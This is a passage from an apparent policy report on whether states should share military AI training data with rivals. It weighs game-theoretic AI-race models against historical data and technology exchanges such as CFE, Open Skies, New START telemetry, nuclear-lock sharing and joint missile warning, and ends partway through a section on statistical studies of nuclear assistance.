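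In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, making the most powerful version safer often increases the danger. When that version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose the cautious version if the laggard catches up. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys the cautious version at once, and both states deploy the powerful one if they draw level. Below 17 per cent, they deploy the powerful version at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21 to 19 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race.

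This is risk compensation, in which a protected actor takes risks it would otherwise have avoided. The effect weakens as safety improves further, because states that already deploy the powerful version at every stage cannot become any less cautious. It also matters less between bitter enemies, who are often deploying dangerous systems already. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work to make a less powerful version safe enough for states to prefer it.

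CNAS had worried that if a rival learned to test its AI better, it would field more effective systems. The risk-compensation result raises another concern, about systems that both sides want to be safe. Suppose a state sends its rival images of fishing boats so that the rival's patrol drone stops mistaking them for warships. If the rival had kept a human operator in charge because of those mistakes, it might now let the drone act alone, even though the drone still misidentifies other objects. The loss of human oversight could then offset the safety benefit of the images. But if the drone was already acting alone, the images would prevent accidents.

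Stafford and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about the technology gap, finding that a close race can be safer than one with a laggard that could still win by deploying a crude system. This happens when enmity is high and the crude system has a decent chance of success. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a design it understands better, and it becomes more careful. If a crude system would hardly ever work, the laggard stays out of the race, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

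Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree with Stafford and colleagues because their models differ on what a state gains when it catches up. In the Emery-Xu model, it gains capability, which makes the race tighter but does not by itself make the technology safer. In the Stafford model, it gains knowledge, which makes a given level of performance safer. Training data could provide either. A state that receives labelled images with good records and test results can learn where its detector fails. Receiving only a finished model improves performance but gives the state much less understanding, which puts it closer to the position of the frustrated laggard.

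### What shared data changes

Stafford and colleagues list large training datasets, along with engineers and computer hardware, among the things that determine a state's abilities in AI. Sharing data therefore raises the recipient's x. It can also change what others know about x, though the two effects need not occur together. Sharing a description of a dataset mainly gives others information, while sharing a copy of the images mainly increases the recipient's abilities.

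Ukraine's closed platform raises allied capability and hides most of that gain from Russia. Judging by the models, some disclosure to Russia would reduce the danger if decisiveness is low, much as honest Soviet figures might have done in the late 1950s. Disclosure could increase the danger if decisiveness is high and the two sides are close in capability.

Whether allied sharing widens or narrows the gap with a rival depends on who was ahead. Suppose the rival has a capability of 1.5 and training on shared data raises an ally's capability by 0.5. If the ally also started at 1.5, it now leads by 0.5, which would remove most of the temptation to cut safety in the illustration above at m = 10. If it started at 1.0, the same data brings it level with the rival and creates the temptation. An ally that starts behind and improves steadily will reach parity before it takes the lead, so a sharing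 programme may pass through a dangerous period even if it ends in a safer position.

A lead does not guarantee calm either, because the frustrated laggard may deploy a crude system before testing it. Stafford and colleagues consider whether outside states should help one side of a great-power race. Their model allows for helping the laggard until it can compete without being reckless, or helping the leader until the laggard gives up. They warn against reading this as general advice, and think that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy may work better. The warning applies strongly to data, because a government cannot choose whether to widen or narrow a gap when it does not know which side is ahead. Public sources do not settle whether Ukraine and its partners are ahead of Russia in target recognition, and the answer may differ by task, for example between recognising armour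 in open country and drones at night.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model of competing companies. It finds that a race to the bottom, in which firms release AI too early to be first, is more likely when their technologies are more alike. Rivals that trained on the same data would probably build more similar systems, so pooling data could add to the pressure to release early even if it left the gap between them unchanged. The effect should be weaker among allies, since they are not mainly racing each other.

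Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. If shared data acts like any other resource, it should speed up development, but faster development would not by itself mean a higher risk of catastrophe.

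### Discoveries in exchange for restraint

The models discussed so far treat capability as something a state has when the race begins or gains by chance. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) instead model a bargain in which the leader keeps sharing some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing a more dangerous technology. They liken it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

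In each period of the model, a state can pay for research that may produce a discovery or a failure that harms both states. Every discovery brings an immediate benefit. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which gives the state that reaches it first a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other. Without an agreement, both states may race until one reaches it, or one may drop out once it falls too far behind.

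Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is now certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because one state experiments instead of two.

No court enforces the agreement. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the agreement ends for good and both go back to what they would have done without it. In this model, the threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing because the laggard is well informed and remains close enough to race, which a security official would usually see as the main drawback of sharing technology.

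Cash is often less reliable than sharing. Suppose the leader pays the laggard to do no research and keeps its own discoveries to itself. The gap grows until the laggard would not race even without the money, and at that point the leader has no reason to pay. Expecting this, the laggard will start racing shortly before the payments stop. Expecting that, the leader will stop paying sooner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the deal never begins. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

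Stafford and Trager find that the argument against cash does not always hold. In some cases both kinds of deal work, and in others only cash does. Cash deals break down when discoveries come quickly, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last so long that the laggard prefers to keep receiving them.

Whether a leader and a laggard agree to share discoveries depends on the size of the gap between them. If small discoveries are worth little, a laggard who is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any deal. If they are worth more, the laggard will always want to do research, and a deal has to satisfy both sides. A laggard who is too close would rather try to win, while a leader who is too far ahead would rather keep its discoveries because the laggard poses no threat. In one numerical example,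 both states cooperate only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses when it is one behind, and the leader refuses when the gap is three or more.

Surprisingly, higher stakes can make agreement easier. If the penalty for losing in that example falls from 4 to 1, no gap will support a deal, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give anything away. Nor will any gap support a deal if the benefit of ordinary discoveries rises above a certain level, because both sides then have too much to gain from their own research.

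The bargain sometimes collapses when the states cannot check on each other. Stafford and Trager first consider a laggard that can do secret research. Using the results would reveal that it had cheated, and so would an accident. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader never agrees to share. For others, especially if the breakthrough is far off or failures are very damaging, the laggard does better by accepting free technology than by paying for a secret programme.

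Stafford and Trager then let the leader hide its discoveries. The laggard can no longer ask for one old discovery in return for each new one, so the leader instead hands one over on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but it is fragile, because a leader with a run of bad luck may reach the date with nothing to give, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. In each version, one side cannot directly see what the other is doing, so the bargain does not depend on perfect inspection. In their paper, which is a preliminary draft, they still expect real agreements to need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

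Training data suits parts of this bargain. Battlefield data loses value as a war changes, so a recipient has reason to want newer images, which the supplier can easily withhold if it shares them through a closed platform. A leader could, for example, share mine-clearing data with a state that agreed not to build AI for hunting mobile missile launchers.

The two technologies are hard to keep apart. In the model, the leader can share older knowledge without helping the laggard reach the breakthrough, as long as the laggard does no research. But images of trucks under trees could help a state find both supply convoys and missile launchers, and a small team could move from one task to the other without building anything visible to a satellite. Mine-clearing data looks safer because it is less relevant to the forbidden use, but that also makes it less attractive to a state that wants the launcher-hunting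 system. The laggard would also have to accept second place in the technology that matters most, which China is unlikely to do.

If such a deal broke down, the two competitors would be closer together than if they had used cash payments. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors in a decisive race are most tempted to cut safety when they are close together.

### Monitoring that reassures can also expose

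Most agreements need some monitoring, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states so often refuse it. Monitoring has to reveal enough about each side's arms for the other to be sure of compliance, but the same information can show the other side where to strike or how to win. If one state needs more monitoring than the other can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even when both would save money by arming less.

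One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had given up its banned weapons would also have revealed a great deal about the regime and its defences to a hostile United States. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had little banned weaponry left.

The trade-off between reassurance and exposure looks severe for a military AI system. Letting inspectors examine training data without copying it, as Fujimoto and Benz suggested, would protect the images, but inspectors could still learn where the system is weak. An agreement that tolerates weaker monitoring, like the bargain in Stafford and Trager's extensions, has a better chance of providing enough reassurance without exposing too much.

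Even when a state shares only a warning about a danger, it can prompt a rival to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that can publish proof of a hazard so that others can defend against it. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory has made progress and accelerate its own work. The rival does so only if the likely progress outweighs its new reason for caution. Laboratories with the most valuable leads stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if rivals speed up.

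Over part of the range in Ding's model, doubling a laboratory's gain from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so episodes of acceleration quadruple. The average progress of the laboratories that publish warnings stays the same, so an observer who studied only the warnings would miss this change. When a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings still reduce that risk overall, because the laboratory would not issue them otherwise. With an outside subsidy, it might issue them even if they did not reduce the risk.

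Ding writes about laboratories, but the mechanism applies fairly well to states. If Washington told Beijing that a certain kind of training data made target detectors attack decoy ambulances, Beijing would learn about the defect and also how far American testing had progressed. The workshop idea of giving states data access in return for accepting monitoring could have the same side effect as a subsidy if states had to report hazards to qualify. Ding finds that adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce the pursuit that follows each public warning. That favours private reports between rivals over published ones, at least where the defence against a hazard does not depend on everyone hearing about it.

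Reassurance helps most when both sides would stop if each could trust the other. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than total defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or to pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

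If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give three outcomes for two equal states in a race about as decisive as m = 10. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this middle case Trust, and it is where inspections or an exchange of informing data could change the outcome. When the race is half as decisive, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, so states pause more readily. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

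Few target-recognition systems would put states in the Trust range, because an army that fears defeat is unlikely to consider a faulty drone worse than losing the war. The model is a much better fit for AI systems that help judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, and the case for telling a rival more about those systems is stronger.

### Where military AI departs from the models

Most of these models assume a race that ends when one state wins a prize. Armies instead replace and retrain detectors continually, and an advantage may last only until the enemy changes its camouflage. Stafford and Trager's model is closer to this because its states benefit from every discovery, but it still ends with a single breakthrough. Without a fixed end point, decisiveness (m) is hard to estimate. Better images may decide a contest between drones and decoys on one stretch of front but have little effect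 on the outcome of the war. For most shared data, a fairly low m therefore seems the more reasonable guess for the rivalry as a whole, which makes openness look better than it does in the bleakest models. Systems that threaten nuclear forces are the likely exception.

Public knowledge of the gap is also a strong assumption. AI is hard to count, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could examine the same test results and each conclude that it was ahead. Disclosure might then leave both confident of winning, an outcome that a model with one known gap leaves out.

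Safety and performance do trade off when testing delays a system that soldiers need now. But the trade-off is less strict than k = x − s implies, because the same images can improve both. The models may therefore overstate the danger of sharing such data, or understate it when a state uses the improvement to give its system more autonomy, as the risk-compensation result predicts.

Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity in their model by excluding teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do the same. This assumption may not hold for a government fighting a war for its survival. Most of the main results also concern two competitors, whereas an alliance has members with different fears, and its rival may have partners and data of its own. Stafford and colleagues extended their model to three or more states and found the same broad pattern. The pattern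 also held when an accident mainly harmed the state that caused it, which describes most military AI better than a shared catastrophe does.

The most serious mismatch is that, in the models that weigh safety against speed, harm comes only from accidents. A perfectly reliable detector of mobile missile launchers would therefore count as completely safe, however much it weakened crisis stability.

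## Past exchanges of military data and technology between rivals

No state is publicly known to have given AI training data to a rival. Since the early 1960s, however, the United States has exchanged other military information with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, from tank counts to the idea behind a lock for nuclear weapons. The exchanges that lasted mostly involved informing data. Rivals shared enabling data less often, usually to prevent an accident or a theft. Their plans to run warning systems or missile defences together never went beyond a trial.

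### Tank counts and aerial photographs

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The two alliances wanted to make it impossible to prepare a large surprise attack in secret. Members exchanged yearly figures on each military unit's holdings, and inspectors could arrive at short notice to check them. Members destroyed or converted more than 70,000 weapons to get under the limits.

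The Vienna Document dates from the same month and was last updated in 2011. It sets no limits, but it covers all 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They exchange figures on their forces every December and announce exercises of more than about 9,000 troops six weeks ahead.

Both exchanges decayed as relations with Russia worsened. Russia suspended the CFE treaty in December 2007, after a quarrel over NATO's enlargement and over an updated version of the treaty that NATO members had not ratified. NATO members stopped sending Russia their figures in 2011, and Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023. The Vienna Document had a loophole that let a state hold an exercise without advance notice if its own troops had none either. Russia held some very large exercises of this kind from 2013. In February 2022, with Russian forces massing on its border,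 Ukraine used the document's procedure for asking about unusual military activity, and Russia did not answer. This gave other governments some warning, though satellite pictures had already given them more. Russia stopped supplying its yearly figures under the document in 2023.

Under the Open Skies treaty of 1992, members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photographed it. The cameras could pick out details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Officials from the observed country rode along, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights after the treaty took effect in 2002. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia left in 2021.

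Of these exchanges, Open Skies came closest to producing training data, though nobody intended it. In 1992 a picture of tanks was useful mainly for checking declared numbers, but a developer today could label it and use it to train a detector for satellites or high-flying aircraft. The treaty allowed members to use the images only for its own purposes, but nobody could have checked what a member did with its copies. If states revived the treaty now, they would be giving rivals data that could help them build military AI, as well as information about their forces.

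### Recordings of missile tests

Telemetry is the set of readings that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, such as its acceleration and the moment each stage separates. Like training data, it consists of long machine recordings from which an expert may learn things the sender did not mean to reveal.

According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the START I treaty of 1991 called for the two sides to share telemetry openly, with few exceptions, so that each could follow the other's missile development. New START, which took effect in 2011, did not limit new types of missile, so the two sides needed less of this data. Each side shared recordings of up to five of its own tests a year, mainly as a sign of openness, and chose which ones to share.

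Missile telemetry was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to share than training data would be. Each had spent decades intercepting the other's test signals from ships, aircraft and ground stations, so broadcasting them openly often revealed little that the other could not already collect. A rival cannot intercept a training set from a distance. Both countries also already knew how to build missiles, whereas a rival that received a training set might learn to build better systems.

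New START also gave each side regular figures on the other's nuclear forces and the right to check them. Inspectors made 18 visits a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The chief US negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, said both countries had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". The data exchange continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and through most of the first year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. In early 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and that the United States responded in kind.

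In 2010, Gottemoeller warned that without the treaty, American knowledge of Russian forces would erode and worst-case thinking would grow (The Moscow Times, 2026). It is too soon to tell whether she was right, and the war has increased mistrust anyway. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to its main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

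### A Vienna Document for military AI

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes applying the older methods to AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, suggests that states tell one another what they spend on military AI research, which weapons they are fitting with AI and how their doctrines are changing. If an AI-guided drone strayed over a border, officials would explain the malfunction through existing points of contact and then add the incident to a shared record.

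States would also demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to one another, as they already do with new tanks and aircraft. An army might show how an armoured vehicle plans its own route without having to reveal the software, algorithm or training dataset. Miotto, like Marijan, doubts that states would open these to an adversary or that anyone could reliably verify them yet. He argues that if a state flies an AI-guided drone along a border, its neighbour may care more about why the drone is there than about how well the software works.

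That is convincing for a surveillance drone but less so for target recognition, where the software largely determines what a weapon can do. An army could replace the model the day after a demonstration without changing how the vehicle looks, whereas a tank count usually stays roughly accurate for months.

There is some precedent for agreement on software. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, which included exchanging doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities. But Miotto thinks states are unlikely to update the Vienna Document soon, and says they would need to rebuild trust before negotiating such measures. Most of the talks he describes have involved like-minded states, which need reassurance least.

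### Safety technology for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The first ones were little more than combination locks. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces, where a rogue officer or an allied government might have seized one. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech.

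The United States has not always been so willing to help. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* uses interviews and archives to compare four decisions.

| Country | Years | Type of technology | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

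Earlier explanations of whether states help rivals secure their nuclear weapons focused on the political drawbacks of such help and the risk of spreading nuclear know-how. Jeffrey Ding argues that the nature of the technology also matters. A state can share a basic device by describing only the idea behind it. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock could prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, they could design their own without the Americans revealing anything about their warheads.

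Later locks were part of the weapon's internal design, and fitting one took tacit knowledge, which experts gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Scientists usually have to teach it in person and must know how to do so without giving away secrets. Jeffrey Ding argues that they can do this only if they have already worked together enough to trust one another. American and Russian scientists had worked together that much by the time they shared complex methods, but the Americans lacked such ties with China and Pakistan.

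The same distinction applies to AI. A state could explain a basic rule, such as "require confirmation from a second sensor before firing", to a rival in a sentence. Engineers trying to find out why a detector mistakes ambulances for troop carriers would probably have to go through the images and labels with the people who built it, which would be much harder for rivals to arrange.

However, the pattern in the table also fits the older explanations. Russia already had thousands of warheads, so making them safer did little to spread nuclear weapons. China and Pakistan had much smaller arsenals and were still improving them.

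China's request for help with PALs shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s and brought the request home. US officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The two countries' weapons scientists barely knew each other then, which fits Jeffrey Ding's theory, but the officials gave a legal reason. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had got help from Russia. If so, the United States lost some influence by refusing and did not keep the technology from China.

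RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the history of PALs. A record of contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, so it helps to start early. But RAND shares CNAS's worry that help with safety could also improve a rival's systems, and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss topics such as incident reporting.

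### Scientists in each other's laboratories

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start exchanges with both Russia and China. He first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed. Americans feared that thieves would steal nuclear material or that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge. The two sides began with basic science, then worked on protecting nuclear material and making warheads safer. They met as equals because the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. Much of this work lasted until Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Washington then suspended many scientific contacts, and Moscow ended most joint work on nuclear security.

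Contact with China was narrower and ended sooner. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues toured Chinese weapons laboratories and learned far more about them than Americans had before. Hecker and his colleagues had already concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked some safety features, such as a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with basic science, and he wanted to include work on weapon safety. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. In the largest joint project, a week-long event in Beijing in June 1998, participants demonstrated ways to guard and account for nuclear material.

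Chinese openness had limits too. During the week of Hecker's visit, China tested a nuclear device that helped it develop warheads for multiple-warhead missiles. Hecker did not know about the test at the time.

In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. China then broke off contact with the US weapons laboratories. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised against ending scientific contacts. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos.

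In 2004 the two sides tried to resume the exchange. The Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. American officials would agree to say it had been legal, but not that it had benefited both countries, because many in Washington still believed the Cox report. Civilian institutes went on working together and secured radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. By July 2026 official contact on nuclear security had stopped, though NTI, an American non-profit, was still bringing experts from both countries together (NTI, 2026).

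Hecker thinks China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted any particular secret, because good methods stay useful after facts about weapons go out of date. The same could be true of AI, where a visitor who has learned how a good team chooses, labels and tests its images would keep that skill after the images are out of date. Rivals that develop a system together might therefore give away more of lasting value than rivals that only exchange files.

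Hecker promoted these exchanges himself, so he has a reason to judge them kindly, though he acknowledges that China had more to learn than the United States did. He also describes a separate exchange between Russian and Chinese weapons scientists, which began in 1992, focused more on weapons-relevant science, and apparently continues. Those two countries had gone from allies to rivals and back. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but after they fell out, China hid some of its facilities in the hills for fear that the Soviets would bomb them. An ally that receives shared data today may also become a rival while the data is still useful.

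### Joint warning and joint defence

In 1995 Russian officers briefly mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a possible nuclear attack. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists later cited such an error as a good reason for a joint missile warning centre. Russia's warning system had gaps, as Steinbruner explains in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, so the United States had an interest in helping Russia identify launches correctly.

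Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information on missile launches, but talks stopped the next spring, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. Both governments then began to worry that computers would fail at the start of 2000, so for about four weeks 18 Russian officers worked beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado. By all accounts they got on well. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) described this agreement as building on the temporary centre's success.

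The center never opened. George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, was keener on missile defence and less interested in working with Russia than his predecessor. The two governments also disagreed on practical matters. In about 2001, Fox News quoted a Pentagon official as saying that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* also reported disputes over sharing costs. Steinbruner mentions reports that local teenagers were drinking in the abandoned building.

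Even a working centre might not have reassured Russia much. Each side would have sent processed reports giving a missile's type, launch time, direction and estimated area of impact, but not the raw sensor data or how uncertain the estimates were. Russian officers would so have found it hard to compare the American reports with their own readings, and in a crisis they might have suspected that the Americans were leaving something out. Steinbruner argues that fuller data would reassure Russia more but would also reveal more about how American sensors worked. An AI model supplied without its training data would raise similar doubts.

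The Russian-American Observation Satellite project (RAMOS) was more ambitious. Two satellites would have watched missiles from different angles and combined their infrared images to calculate where the missiles were heading. Both countries would have helped to develop and operate the satellites, so each would have known more about how the data was produced. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2004, after more than a decade of studies and negotiations. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, officials under President Obama discussed another centre for combining warning data, this time with NATO. That plan was not carried out either.

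In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, and he later said repeatedly that the United States would share the results with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union feared that such a shield would let the United States strike first and then block a weakened reply. When Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery.

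Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer. The defences did not exist yet, a later president could have broken the promise, and the Soviet Union would have been vulnerable while it waited. Rivals considering a deal on AI would probably trust a small, regular supply of data, like the steady sharing in Stafford and Trager's model, more than a promise of a finished system.

### Why some exchanges lasted

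The table compares how long each exchange worked and what it most resembles in military AI.

| Exchange | How long it worked | Nearest equivalent in military AI |
|---|---|---|
| CFE and Vienna Document figures | About 15 and 30 years with Russia | A list of AI-equipped weapons |
| Open Skies photographs | Nearly 20 years | Unlabelled images for a vehicle detector |
| New START telemetry | About 12 years | Records of a system's field tests |
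| Basic nuclear safety methods for the Soviet Union | A few years | A general safety rule |
| Laboratory work with Russia | About 20 years | Engineers studying a detector's failures together |
| Laboratory work with China | About 4 years | The same, on a narrow range of topics |
| Joint missile warning | One trial of about 4 weeks | A model's outputs without its training data |
| RAMOS | Never launched | Joint development of a system |
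| Reagan's missile defence offer | Never began | A promise to share a finished model later |

The lasting treaty exchanges benefited because both sides sent the same kind of information and could check much of what they received with their own satellites or inspectors. The joint warning centre was less balanced because American sensors were better, so the United States had more secrets to protect and Russia had more to gain.

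States that shared enabling knowledge with a rival usually feared an accident or theft that could also harm their own people. Few kinds of training data would give them that reason to share.

Keeping to less sensitive subjects did not guarantee that an exchange would last. American and Chinese scientists mostly worked on guarding nuclear material, which did little to improve either country's warheads, but a spy scandal still ended the programme. American work with Russia covered more sensitive subjects and lasted much longer. Russia's obvious need for help in the 1990s and the lack of a comparable scandal may explain the difference as well as the technology does.

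### Whether trust came first

Better relations usually came before the larger exchanges. President Eisenhower proposed mutual surveillance flights in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected the idea as a way to spy. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, as the Cold War was ending, and states signed a treaty within three years. The CFE treaty and the laboratory visits also followed a great improvement in relations.

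Rivals did not always need to trust each other to take smaller steps. McNaughton gave his speech on nuclear locks two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In September 2001, when the terrorist attack on the Pentagon cut normal military communications with Moscow, the United States could still reach Russia through a link the two countries had set up in the 1980s to reduce nuclear risks. As TIME describes, Washington used the link to tell the Russian defence ministry that it was raising its alert level and that this was "not directed at Russia".

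Cooperation also seems to have created some trust, mainly among the people who took part. Hecker cites research by the historian Pete Millwood, who argues that scientific exchanges in the 1970s helped the United States and China establish formal relations. But those exchanges made little progress until President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, so politics and science probably helped each other. Hecker also cites Brad Roberts's review of later unofficial talks on nuclear weapons. Roberts found that they helped each side understand the other's thinking but did not greatly reduce mistrust between the two governments.

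New START is the best evidence that rivals can keep exchanging military data after losing the trust that led them to start, since the United States and Russia continued for years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. But the exchange stopped during the war in Ukraine, when each side had the most reason to worry about the other's nuclear forces.

### What these cases cannot prove

Historians and political scientists tend to study exchanges that left documents and witnesses. They may never hear of an offer that officials rejected in private, or of secret sharing that went badly. Jeffrey Ding improves on this by including two refusals, but he studies four decisions by one country, which is not enough to separate the effect of the technology from the effects of politics and timing. The United States took part in nearly all the exchanges above, so they may reflect American habits more than the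 behavior of rivals in general.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the exchanges. European armies shrank in the 1990s while their governments exchanged yearly data under the CFE treaty, but the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had little money for tanks. Relations might have improved just as much without the data. The exchanges that broke down may also have prevented incidents that nobody recorded.

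Most of the cases involve nuclear weapons, and both sides knew that a single mistake could kill millions. Few errors by a target detector would be as dangerous, so rivals have less reason to help each other avoid them. Researchers need to compare many pairs of states, including pairs that shared nothing, to separate the effects of sharing from the conditions that make states willing to share.

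## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance, defence agreements and arms races

Political scientists have compared large numbers of states to study nuclear technology, defence agreements and arms races, but not the sharing of training data. Nuclear technology is the closest parallel to training data because the recipient can use it for something the supplier did not intend. The United States gave Iran a research reactor in the 1960s. According to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran secretly used fuel from that reactor between 1988 and 1992 in experiments on extracting plutonium, a bomb material.

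### Whether nuclear help spreads nuclear weapons

Four studies disagree partly because they count different kinds of help. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation, including deals to train scientists, and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. The effect sizes in the table come from his earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*.

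*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counts only "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning help with weapon design, large amounts of bomb-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. It excludes ordinary civilian help. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) covers technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most of that aid goes to fields such as medicine and farming, so the study singles out projects on nuclear fuel and reactors. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) examines whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek the bomb.

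| Study | Period | Help or technology counted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 1950–2000 | Each civilian agreement | Hazard of starting a weapons programme up 11–12%; of acquiring a weapon, up 8–12% |
| Kroenig | 1945–2000, 156 countries | Any sensitive assistance | Hazard of acquiring a weapon about 8 times higher |
| Brown and Kaplow | 1972–2000 | Fuel and reactor projects under way | Chance of having a weapons programme rises from 0.14% to 0.75% when projects rise from 0.7 to 4.1 |
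| Miller | 1954–2000 | Power reactor running or being built | No clear effect on starting a weapons programme |

The hazard is roughly the chance that a country takes the step in a given year if it has not already done so. It is very low for most countries, so the risk can remain small even after an eightfold increase.

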